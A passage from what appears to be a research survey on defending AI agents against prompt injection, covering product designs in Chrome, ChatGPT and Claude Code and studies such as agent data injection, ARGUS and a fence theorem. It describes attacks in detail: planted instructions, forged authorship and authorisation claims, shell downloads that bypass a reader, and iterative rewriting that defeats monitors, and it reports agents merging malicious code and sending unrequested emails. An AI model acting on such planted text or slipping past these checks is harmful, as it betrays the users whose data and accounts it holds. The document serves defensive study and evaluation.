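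AirGapAgent also protects data better when its instructions include the purpose of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the general area of a task, such as health care or recommendations, the share of private facts it protected fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For film suggestions, the share fell from 95.7% to 50.0%. The minimizer no longer had enough information to identify which facts the task required, much as a specialist agent that sees only its own step lacks the information to identify whether that step is part of a fraud.

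One remedy is a separate checker, like the validator in AgentSys, that compares actions with the user's request. It suits injection attacks, where the user is honest, so an action that doesn't fit the request is suspicious. When the user is malicious, every step of the fraud fits the request, so the checker would also have to judge whether the request itself is harmful. Hagag and colleagues did not test such a checker.

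Their rates don't measure successful injection either. But if planted text took over an orchestrator, specialists that saw only their own instructions would be unlikely to notice that the work no longer matched the user's request.

Sometimes the purpose of a request is itself private. For example, a user may ask for a restaurant table near the clinic where she is having cancer treatment. The assistant that talks to the restaurant needs a version of her request that gives the neighbourhood but leaves out the reason, while the model that checks the assistant's actions may need the original.

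## Chrome, ChatGPT and Claude Code: limits on reading in released products

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released products that limit what a model reads or how outside text reaches it. Google designed the agent in its Chrome browser to see only sites relevant to the task. OpenAI offers a stricter mode of ChatGPT that browses stored copies of web pages. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, usually reads a web page in a separate model call and gives the main model only the answer. The companies' own descriptions of these designs include no figures for how much the limits reduce successful injections. Outside researchers have found some of the designs' weak points.

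### Browsers without isolation

An agentic browser has a built-in agent that opens pages, clicks and types for the user. The user is often logged in to her bank and social media, and the agent's requests reuse her logins. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes the company's attacks on several of these browsers. In one attack, the user asks for a summary of a page that contains planted instructions. Following them, the agent opens a second site where she has an account, reads her name there and sends it out as part of a web address.

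An ordinary web page could not do this, because browsers' same-origin policy stops a program on one site from reading the user's data on another (an origin is roughly a site's address). But the agent puts text from both sites into one context, where the policy has no effect.

Some of the attacks needed only one site. In one, a malicious direct message on Instagram made the agent leak contact names or parts of messages when the user asked for a summary of her page. Others needed no private data, such as one in which a planted document made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon.

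Trail of Bits did not name the browsers, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosing the flaws. It also did not report success rates or how many browsers it had tested. Its findings show that more than one released browser lacked isolation at the start of 2026, but not how common the problem was.

The company's short-term remedy is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. A hijacked agent then has little to steal. But the agent can't check an order or answer a message unless the user logs in again in that browser, which removes much of the convenience.

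For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The software would keep a list of every origin whose text has entered the conversation. The agent could contact any site if the list were empty, and only the listed origin if there were just one. It could contact no site if there were two or more, because nobody can determine which origin influenced the model.

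### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google had announced a less strict design a month earlier. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Chrome will keep two lists of origins, called Agent Origin Sets, for each task. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable origins.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site goes on the read-only list and a grocery shop on the read-writable list. The recipe page also shows an advertisement from another company's site in an iframe, which displays one site inside another. The advertiser's origin is on neither list, so Chrome does not send the advertisement to the model, although the user still sees it. The agent also cannot access her bank account, even if she is logged in.

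The agent may need another site during the task, for example if the first shop has no saffron. The planner proposes the new site, and a separate model, which has not read any web content, checks whether the site is relevant to the user's request. Chrome adds the origin and opens the page only if the site passes this check. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself. A fixed rule also restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, so that a hijacked planner cannot hide stolen data in an invented address. The user can share other open pages with the agent, but text on those pages cannot add an origin without the check.

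Another model, the User Alignment Critic, vets every proposed action. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. Google based it partly on CaMeL.

The agent could not complete this task under the rule that Trail of Bits proposes, because after reading the recipe it could contact only the recipe site and not the shop. Google's design lets the agent use both sites if a model judges them relevant to the task. This check would probably stop the agent from opening the user's bank if a comment under the recipe told it to, but it might allow a fraudulent shop that sold saffron.

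The lists also apply to whole sites, but an attacker may be only one of many people who write on a site. A planted review on the grocery shop's page comes from the shop's origin, so the agent reads it along with the prices. Parker says injections can appear in user reviews, and calls the planner "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages. The Instagram attack would also get past the lists, because the malicious message and the contact names come from the same origin.

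Chrome has other defences for such cases. A classifier checks each page for injections while the planner works. The agent has to ask the user before it opens certain banking or medical sites, and it should also ask before it pays for something or sends a message. Chrome can sign in with a saved password if the user agrees, but the model has no direct access to the password, a restriction that causes the user very little inconvenience.

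It is unclear how much of the read restriction Google has released. According to Parker, the first version tracked only the read-writable list, which mainly limits where the agent can act. Berschadski repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but did not say whether it now also tracks the read-only list.

Google tests these defences with automatically generated malicious sites and measures the attack success rate after each change, but neither Parker nor Berschadski gives that rate or says how many ordinary tasks fail because the agent cannot see something. For example, a hotel's website might load its booking calendar from another company, and the agent could not use the calendar unless the check recognised that company as relevant. Parker expected Google to adjust the design to reduce "unnecessary friction". Google also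 pays researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach, which may reveal flaws but does not measure how well the lists work.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations such as companies, schools and healthcare providers, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the intended users as a small group with high security needs, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people.

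The table is based on OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page for the setting.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not fetch or display images from the web |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, an editing workspace | No network access |
| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files but can read those the user uploads |
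| Memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, the coding agent | Network access unchanged |

In ordinary browsing, a hijacked model could send stolen data to an attacker by requesting an address on the attacker's server with the data written into it, much as EchoLeak did with an image link. In Lockdown Mode, the model reads cached copies of pages that OpenAI already holds, so no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls and the attacker's server receives nothing.

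OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode does not keep injections out of the context, and that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file may still make an answer wrong. The mode mainly restricts outgoing communication, one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, and limits what the model reads largely as a side effect. For example, someone who asks whether her flight is delayed may get yesterday's information or none, even though nobody has tampered with the airline's page.

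Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works, so an attack may still have an effect after a user turns the mode off. Users can do this for a single chat. If a cached page had earlier made ChatGPT save a false memory, as Pulipaka and colleagues did with planted documents, ChatGPT could retrieve that memory in the unrestricted chat. OpenAI does not describe such a case, but a user with high security needs may want to turn memory off too.

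Connected apps, such as a company's file storage, leave another gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes to them, when either conflicts with its protections. In company workspaces, administrators decide which apps remain available and what the model may do in them. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions whose results an attacker might see, such as posting a comment on a page that outsiders can read. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky because reading changes nothing an outsider could observe, but reading also brings more private data into the context.

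OpenAI expects Lockdown Mode to reduce data theft substantially but does not guarantee that the mode will prevent it, and neither page gives a measured reduction. A success rate matters less for the features that the mode switches off, because a model cannot leak data through a tool it does not have. Data might still leak through the apps that remain available or through routes that OpenAI has not thought of.

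### Claude Code's separate reader

Claude Code comes closest to the split between planner and reader described earlier. For most fetches, its WebFetch tool runs a separate model call over the web page, and the main model receives that call's answer instead of the page. Anthropic's security documentation lists this separation among the safeguards against prompt injection.

*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (October 2025), an outsider's analysis, describes how Claude Code reads a web page. The software downloads the page, converts it to simply formatted text and cuts it off after 100 KB. It then gives the text and a question to a small model, at that time Claude Haiku 3.5, with instructions to answer concisely from the page alone and to quote at most 125 characters from any source. If the address redirects to a different host, the software reports this to the main model, which must make a new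 request to continue. Anthropic may have changed these details since.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to connect her shop to a payment service. The service's documentation is on a public page, where someone has planted an instruction to upload the project's secret keys. Claude Code queries a reader for the values the payment function needs. If the reader works properly, it returns only those values, and the planted instruction never enters the main context, so it cannot influence later steps.

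This protection is weaker than that of CaMeL or FIDES, because the main model reads a free-text answer and keeps all its tools afterwards. A hijacked reader could write the attacker's instruction into that answer. The 125-character limit on quotes would not reliably prevent this, because the reader could ignore the limit and a harmful instruction could fit within it.

As in AgentSys, the reader can also leave out useful information that the main model's request did not cover. A developer who needs an exact copy of a long code sample may not get one.

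Claude Code can also delegate a task to a subagent, an agent with its own context. According to Anthropic's description of the tools, the main agent receives only the subagent's final result, not its tool calls or their outputs. This keeps most of what the subagent reads out of the main context. But a subagent has tools, so it could cause harm before it returns anything, like a hijacked worker in AgentSys.

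Anthropic does not separate reading in this way in the fetch tool it offers to developers who build their own agents. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool retrieves the full text of a page for Claude to analyse. Developers worried about data theft can turn it off, limit the number of fetches or allow only certain domains.

None of this documentation includes a success rate for attacks on the separate reader. Anthropic has published results for a different safeguard, Auto Mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions so the user does not have to approve each one. Auto Mode has been the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans since mid-August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests they see, many of them probably by reflex, and gives this as one reason for the change. In a study with 1,053 paid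 testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and Auto Mode stopped 89%.

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in Auto Mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of Codex, so some of the attacks did work on another current agent. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, which covers much less than 720 different attacks would. The result also combines the model's resistance with the effect of Auto Mode, so it cannot show how much a separate reader contributes.

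### A download that bypassed the reader

Johann Rehberger, who reported the later Copilot flaw, tested whether that result would hold against an attack aimed specifically at Claude Code. He published the test under his pseudonym in late August as *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), and it was widely reported in September. In the test, the user asks Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5 model in Auto Mode, to summarise a website, and the attacker's code ends up running on the user's computer.

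The material that caused this bypassed the separate reader. By Rehberger's account, Claude Code usually tried WebFetch first and, when that failed, switched on its own to downloading the material with a shell command (a command to the computer's operating system). In some runs it used the shell from the start. Nothing summarises what a shell command downloads, so the files reached the computer as the attacker had written them.

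Rehberger chose this route because an attack through WebFetch would have had to defeat the reader as well. This suggests that the reader is at least an obstacle, but he did not test how strong it is. More basically, his demonstration shows that a separate reader protects an agent only if the agent cannot fetch the same material another way.

Willison (2026) first described the attack as a prompt injection, then added a correction after one of his readers pointed out that Claude never followed any malicious instruction from the website. The harm came from the files around the agent as it carried out the user's request fairly sensibly. A filter that looked for planted instructions would therefore have found little. Sending all web content through the reader would have prevented this attack by keeping the files off the computer, but a coding agent that cannot download files also cannot install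 the software many projects need.

Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him as saying the results were representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. With five runs per version, one different outcome changes a rate by 20 points, so the exact figures mean little, but they are still far above zero successes in 720 attempts. CAISI found a similar gap when it replaced AgentDojo's standard attacks with ones written for a specific model.

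In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the attacker's program, but Auto Mode blocked its command. The classifier had allowed the steps that started the program, perhaps because each looked harmless.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the system was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described Auto Mode as a convenience feature that relies on a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. Anthropic closed his report with the status "Informative", according to the Russian computer magazine Хакер's article *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026). The company did not answer The Register, which also covered the attack.

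This response is consistent with Anthropic's announcement, which warned that Auto Mode does not remove all risk. It is less satisfying for a user who kept the default setting. She would have seen nothing to approve and would probably have thought it was safe to ask for a summary.

### Limits around the agent

Rehberger recommends isolating coding agents from the rest of the computer in a container or virtual machine and restricting their network access. Anthropic has made a similar argument. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (July 2026) summarises the company's position that training, prompts and classifiers can influence a model but cannot guarantee what it does, so fixed limits must restrict which files and networks it can reach.

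Claude Code has an optional sandbox of this kind, which lets the agent write only in the project's folder and blocks network access by default. With the sandbox on, the shell download in Rehberger's attack would presumably have failed unless the user had allowed that site. Users can also forbid particular download commands, but Anthropic warns that such a rule matches a command only as written, whereas the sandbox blocks the connection itself.

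These limits also help when no untrusted text is involved. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an employee fell for a phishing message and asked Claude Code to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A separate reader would have made no difference, because the instruction came from the user.

Restricting an agent to trusted sites can also fail. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers because it needed them to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. EchoLeak had used an approved Microsoft Teams service in a similar way. Anthropic now checks which account a request belongs to as well as where it is going.

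Chrome's read-writable sites carry the same risk. If the grocery shop in the earlier example lets customers post public reviews, a hijacked agent could post private information in a review, where the attacker could read it. Chrome would depend on the User Alignment Critic to reject the action or on the agent to ask the user before posting.

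## Agent data injection: attacks that use false facts instead of instructions

Suppose a developer runs into an error in an open-source program and asks her coding agent to apply the fix the project's maintainer suggested on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can comment there, so she limits the agent to the maintainer's advice. A stranger posts a comment containing a command, and the agent misreads that part as a separate comment by the maintainer. It then runs the command on her computer.

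The comment gives the agent a false fact rather than an instruction to abandon its task, so the agent does what the developer asked but relies on that fact. Choi, Kim and colleagues named this kind of attack "agent data injection" in July 2026, in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They observe that a tool's output mixes facts supplied by the tool, such as who sent a message, with text written by outsiders, such as the message itself. In the attack, the model mistakes the outsider's text for the tool's facts.

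The false documents in PoisonedRAG were different because the model correctly identified them as ordinary passages from a collection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey from March 2026, had already listed malicious data as a separate danger from planted instructions.

### What the researchers falsified

In the attack on web agents, the user asks for a summary of a shop's product reviews. One planted review makes the agent click "Buy Now" when it tries to open the rest of a review. The false fact is the identifier the agent uses to refer to a button. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, an open-source agent. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each button a random identifier that an attacker can hardly predict.

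The attack with the false maintainer succeeded against Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In another attack, the user asked the same three agents to review an outsider's proposed change to a project and merge it if it looked good. The outsider's description of the change contained a false record of the review step, which showed harmless code. The agents judged that code and merged the real, malicious change without looking at it.

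Choi and colleagues also got ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong sender of an email, and Claude Code to attribute a Slack message to the channel's administrator.

Asking the user for approval did not help much. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, but its message did not identify the button. Claude Code asked before installing the attacker's package but described it as the one the maintainer had suggested. The agent fetched the comments with GitHub's own tools, so they did not pass through Claude Code's separate web reader.

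The researchers reported the flaws before publishing. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. Nanobrowser had not replied. No one has publicly reported use of the attack outside research.

### Success rates with and without defences

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside an agent, asking questions such as who wrote the first comment. When the models read structured records, the false data changed the answer in 31% to 43% of cases. When they read web pages, it changed the answer in 33% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and in 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

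They then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, the data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's existing planted instructions. The table shows how the data injections fared against several defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1 |
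| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies incoming text | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare actions with the user's request | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then runs each application separately | 40.7 |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable tag to the name of each field | 28.7 |
| CaMeL, no policies | Hides untrusted text from the planner | 25.0 |
| CaMeL, normal | Also checks where values came from | 23.1 |
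| Progent | Restricts tool calls | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on values | 0 |

Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions but none of the data injections, which contain no suspicious instructions. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human, but it gave the right reason for only one referral. These attacks are hard for such a check to detect because the agent's action still matches the user's request.

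Hiding untrusted text from CaMeL's planner roughly halved the attacks' success rate. The reader still extracted false values, and the planner's program used them, much as a hijacked reader could alter the body of an email. Labels should stop many of these attacks, but CaMeL's normal mode dropped them when the reader extracted a value. Choi and colleagues consider this a programming error and reported it, so the 23.1% is weak evidence about the design. In strict mode, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

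Random tags reduced benign utility by only about 3 points. The attacks that got past them typically added a false item to a list, such as an extra bank transaction, and the agent included it when calculating a total. Deleting suspicious characters from untrusted text worked well in the tests without an agent, but it damaged links and file paths that the models needed.

These were fixed attacks on one model, so a determined attacker might do better. But an attacker needs to find out how the agent formats its data, which is harder for a service that runs in the cloud.

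### Contextual integrity

In the GitHub attack, the data included the correct author, but the model misread it. An agent may also have to act on a claim that nothing in its context can confirm. For example, an employee's email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. If the agent ignores the claim, it refuses legitimate refunds, but if it accepts the claim, anyone can invent an approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this case in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal.

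Their argument relies on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether it is appropriate to pass on private information depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's test result may go to her doctor but not to her employer. Under the theory, the relevant factors are who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what condition it is shared, such as the patient's consent.

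AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian also worked on, applied this theory to the sharing of personal data, and the new paper applies it to actions. Before an assistant confirms a contract by email, it should consider who is asking, who will receive the reply, whose interests are at stake, what the reply commits the user to, and whether she authorised it. An attacker needs to falsify only one of these. For example, an attacker could try to falsify the authorisation crudely by writing "Ignore previous instructions", or more convincingly by politely claiming that the user agreed last week.

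The researchers used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing the two versions. An AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing would score 0.5.

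The low scores are partly due to the design. The emails contained none of the phrases that such classifiers look for, and the claim of authorisation could have been true. Even a careful human who saw only the email could not have known whether it was.

When the user asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false authorisation and 49.8% of the neutral emails. The false claim added only about 4 percentage points, so the larger problem was that the model often replied without being asked. Meta-SecAlign, which was trained to resist injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

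Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to deceive at first. The prepared emails made it send a reply in 0.67% of 150 such scenarios. The researchers then had another copy of the model write new emails, with up to 15 rounds of revision in each of three parallel runs. This raised the success rate to 96.7%, or 145 of the 150 scenarios. The most common successful lie was an invented earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The attacker's first email already worked 61.4% of the time, so much of the increase came from better lies rather than repeated attempts. The best emails, unchanged, also succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

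### When the agent cannot tell a true claim from a false one

The paper's appendix gives a short proof of the general argument. Suppose the agent receives exactly the same information in two situations. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. If the agent pays with probability *p*, it pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or higher. Better training cannot change this, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two situations.

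The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that some systems may not have one, and that a reliable way to check the claim would remove the dilemma. For example, if the agent can ask the department head, her answer will differ between the two cases.

Removing text from the context can create the dilemma, because the agent may need that text as evidence to refuse a request. The researchers tested this with 300 conversations in which a user let the agent handle one type of request from a colleague, who later asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 29.9% of the time when it had no earlier requests to compare it with, and 7.0% of the time when it had seen some legitimate ones. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Clearing the context after each request would lose this benefit, but an attacker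 who took part in the earlier conversation could also use that conversation to make a later request look normal.

A clear statement from the user can also help. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. When the user had said that external messages needed her approval, the share of cases in which the agent sent the message fell from 34% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 65% to 12% for GPT-5.2.

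### Facts that software can check

The proof does not cover the false maintainer. GitHub records the author of every comment, so software could discard comments by anyone other than the maintainer before the model reads them, including the stranger's comment that contains the false maintainer. Choi and colleagues did not test this restriction, but it is the same kind as Microsoft's rule on external email. It has the same drawback, because the agent would also miss a comment from another user warning that the maintainer's fix does not work.

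The 96.7% result in the email experiment is also weaker evidence for the proof than it appears. The user's request did not authorise sending anything in any of the 150 scenarios, so a tool filter like AgentDojo's, which chooses tools from the user's request alone, should have withheld the email tool and stopped every attack. Software could also have checked whether the user's supposed earlier message was in her sent mail. The assistant had neither safeguard, and it was instructed to send emails without asking when it judged this appropriate. A filter would be too strict for a user who had given standing permission, unless the software kept a record of that permission where outsiders could not change it.

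Text from a known source can still be false, since a supplier can send a false invoice from its own address and a thief can use a maintainer's account. *Origin Is All You Need* (September 2026) proposes tracking the origin of each token inside the model, so that untrusted text can inform an answer without acting as an instruction. The model could still repeat a false price from a page it is allowed to use.

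Some tasks need only one number from outside. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a spare part if a shop's website lists it for less than €50. Limiting the reader's answer to a number keeps out instructions and false authors, but anyone who can alter the page can still change €60 to €45. If the page is the only source, the agent receives the same number as it would from an honest page listing €45, so the proof applies in full.

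The harm is much smaller, though. The attacker can influence whether the agent orders this part, but a spending limit at checkout would block the order if the real price were too high. The proof measures how many decisions are wrong, not how much harm they do. A false account number on a bill is more dangerous than a false price, but it is easier to check because software can compare it with the account the user paid last month.

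### ARGUS: checking the grounds for an action

In other tasks, the outside text has to determine more than one value. A user may ask an agent to pay her latest electricity bill, or to do what Alice asked in an email. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls these context-dependent tasks. The category is broader than Costa and colleagues' data-dependent tasks because it includes tasks where only the details of a known action come from a document.

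Suppose an attacker has added a note to the electricity bill requesting a service charge of the same amount, payable to another account. A tool filter would allow this payment because the agent needs the payment tool to pay the bill. Hiding the bill from the agent would prevent both payments.

ARGUS lets the agent read the bill but checks the agent's reasons before it pays. ARGUS records which texts and earlier steps led to each action. A model divides each new text into passages and labels as anomalous any that conflict with the task or lack support in what the agent has already read. Anomalous passages stay in the context because deleting them made the agent less useful in early tests.

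When the agent proposes an action that would change something, such as a payment, ARGUS traces each detail back to the passages that support it. If the account number comes only from the anomalous note, ARGUS blocks the payment and tells the agent to verify the payee. If the ordinary passages are enough to justify the details, the note does not block the payment. ARGUS also compares the action with limits taken from the user's request, so a bill can supply an amount but cannot turn a payment into an email.

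To test this, Weng and colleagues built AgentLure, a benchmark with 40 context-dependent tasks and eight attacks on each. Both the agent and the checks used GPT-4o-mini. Results are percentages.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 38.4 | 28.8 |
| Tool filter | 65.0 | 35.3 | 8.8 |
| MELON | 65.0 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
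| DRIFT | 80.0 | 35.0 | 8.1 |
| ARGUS | 87.5 | 34.1 | 3.8 |

ARGUS used 24% more tokens than the undefended agent. When there was no attack, it completed only two fewer of the 40 tasks, a drop of 5 percentage points. This suggests that an agent can use untrusted text to choose its actions without accepting everything in it. But under attack, the agent completed little more than a third of its tasks with or without ARGUS, so an attacker who cannot redirect a payment may still be able to prevent it.

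Most of ARGUS's protection came from the labels. When Weng and colleagues treated every text as harmless and kept the other checks, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%. A model assigns these labels after reading the attacker's text, so a false author name could fool it as easily as it fools the agent. They did not test ARGUS against the attacks by Choi and colleagues.

In a test of adaptive attacks, the people who had written the original attacks received a full description of ARGUS, including its prompts and its reasons for blocking each attempt, and rewrote their texts. The success rate rose to 5.9%. For false messages passed from one agent to another, it rose from 2.5% to 15.0%, probably because such messages normally contain claims about what the user wants. Each final rewrite got only one scored attempt, so an automated search like the one by Nasr and colleagues might find more weaknesses.

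In one of the successful adaptive attacks, the attacker forged the whole invoice, and his account number was the only one the agent could find. ARGUS traced the payment to the invoice, found nothing that contradicted it and allowed the payment. A genuine invoice would have produced the same evidence, as in the proof by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. Weng and colleagues suggest using digitally signed records, checking with the issuer and comparing the invoice with other documents, each of which gives the agent evidence that the forger does not control.

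## The fence theorem: withdrawing tools after the first untrusted text

ARGUS lets an agent read an invoice and then checks the grounds for each payment. A simpler approach also lets the agent read anything, but takes away the tools it could misuse. This is the main alternative to context restriction, and it has its own drawbacks.

### Choosing the tools before reading

Before the agent reads any data, AgentDojo's tool filter removes the tools that the user's request does not seem to need. It lowered the attack success rate to 7.5% in the original tests by Debenedetti and colleagues.

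In later measurements, the filter stopped most standard attacks, but its effect on ordinary tasks varied. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for 76 tasks from existing logs. With the filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a new run in which 11.8% of attacks succeeded and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 58.3%.

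The *NOMOS* test has 144 attack pairs and 16 ordinary tasks, the same size as AgentDojo's bank setting. Costa and colleagues had found that many tasks in that setting depend on what the agent reads. This may explain the loss, because the agent cannot get back a tool that the filter has removed. *NOMOS* instead proposes checking each tool call against a written policy. This defence stopped every attack in the same test and lowered benign utility by 8.3 points.

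Limits on actions can reduce an agent's utility far more on longer tasks. *AutoDojo* tests Progent, which restricts tool calls, on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash 36.7%. With Progent, both completed less than 7%, although Progent had hardly reduced utility on AgentDojo.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a rule of thumb for deciding when an agent may act on its own. It lists three properties:

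- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these within a session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because changing state includes actions such as deleting a file.

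Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that summarises a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. Without A, Email-Bot reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it has no real inbox to steal from. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or must wait for the user to check the draft. Removing A or B restricts the context, so only removing C lets the assistant read the whole inbox.

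An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then gain that access once the software has permanently turned off its external communication.

Meta warns that an agent following the rule can still give false answers, and that a user may approve a harmful draft without reading it. The rule also depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. An agent with no private data could still order goods or send spam if the developer hasn't classified the shop or the mail account as a sensitive system.

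### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Meta does not prove that its rule works. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that a related rule works for a simplified model of an agent.

A proof needs a definition of security, and the obvious one, that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's data, is too strict. If Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, the assistant fails this definition even when it works as she intended.

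Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, which is software that allows or denies each tool call and each attempt to read untrusted text. The reference agent uses the text as data but never obeys instructions in it, while the real agent may obey them at any time. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks.

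Dongol defines a leak by comparing two runs, r₁ and r₂, in which the user's secrets may differ. Act(r) is the text the attacker supplies in a run, and Obs(r) is what the attacker observes. The agent leaks if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) but Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂), because the attacker can then tell the two sets of secrets apart. Relative security requires that whenever the agent leaks, the reference agent also leaks between the same two sets of secrets, though the attacker may need to send it a different text.

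Suppose Alice's assistant obeys an instruction in an email to send her calendar. The reference agent would have sent the same calendar in response to a genuine meeting request, so the injection leaks nothing extra. If the assistant also obeys an instruction to include a password reset code, it is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent send that code.

An agent can also meet the definition despite a serious leak. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret number once and learn only whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent send the number itself. The agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two possible numbers, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version that rules out this case, and the fence theorem holds for it too.

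### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. According to the fence theorem, if the fence withdraws all the tools that a planted instruction could call, and nothing later restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan.

In Dongol's example, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. The email contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. Without a fence, the attacker receives the number. The fence makes the monitor withdraw the tool for opening pages when the agent reads the email, so the request fails. Alice still gets her summary because the plan never needed that tool.

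The proof compares the real agent and the reference agent step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it without any visible sign, and the reference agent waits. At every other step, both agents act identically and get the same response from the monitor. The attacker therefore observes the same calls from both.

Claude Code helped write the proofs, and Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified them. This makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but Isabelle cannot check whether the simplified agent resembles a real one.

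### Early, middle and late fences

A plan can also withdraw the tools itself by calling a lock, which blocks sending for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three places to put the lock.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
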